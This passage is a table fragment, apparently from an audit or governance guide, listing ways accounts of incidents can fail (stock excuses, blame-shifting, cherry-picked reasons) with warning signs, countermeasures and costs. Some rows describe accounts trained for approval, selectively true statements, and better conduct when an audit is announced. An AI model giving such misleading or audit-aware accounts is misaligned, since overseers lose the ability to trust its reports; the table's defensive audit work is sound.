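| Mystification | Hints at reasons that nobody may see | Show the reasons to an auditor with a duty of confidence | The auditor's time, and some risk of a leak |
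| Endless referral | The same party appears twice in the chain | The first party must answer until another accepts the duty in writing | The first party may have to answer for other people's faults |
| Switching identity | The agent's role changes after a complaint | Define the role in the contract and keep the vendor's sales material | Longer negotiations, and perhaps a higher price |
| Stock excuse | Readers cannot match the accounts to the incidents | Require a record entry for every cause | More accounts that give the cause as "unknown", which people may dislike |
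| Too many accidents | More pleas than the audited rate predicts | Check every plea of that kind, and keep the audited rate up to date | Staff time, and delays for true pleas |
| Free admission | No remedy and no named person | Attach both to every admission | Admissions become more expensive, so the hospital needs more audits |
| Blaming the AI or one user | No mention of who set the permissions | List everyone who made a relevant decision | Slower reports, and staff who fear blame |
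| Account trained for approval | Acceptance rises, but readers get worse at telling true accounts from false ones | Reward an account only after testing its causal claims | At least one extra run per account |
| Cherry-picked reason | True statements that leave out an awkward fact | Fix the template and the standard of choice in advance | A rigid form may have no place for an unusual but important fact |
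| Account written for the auditor | Reasoning that anticipates a reviewer, or better conduct when an audit is announced | Audit at random and judge the act before reading the account | Judges do part of the work twice, and honest staff may resent surprise audits |
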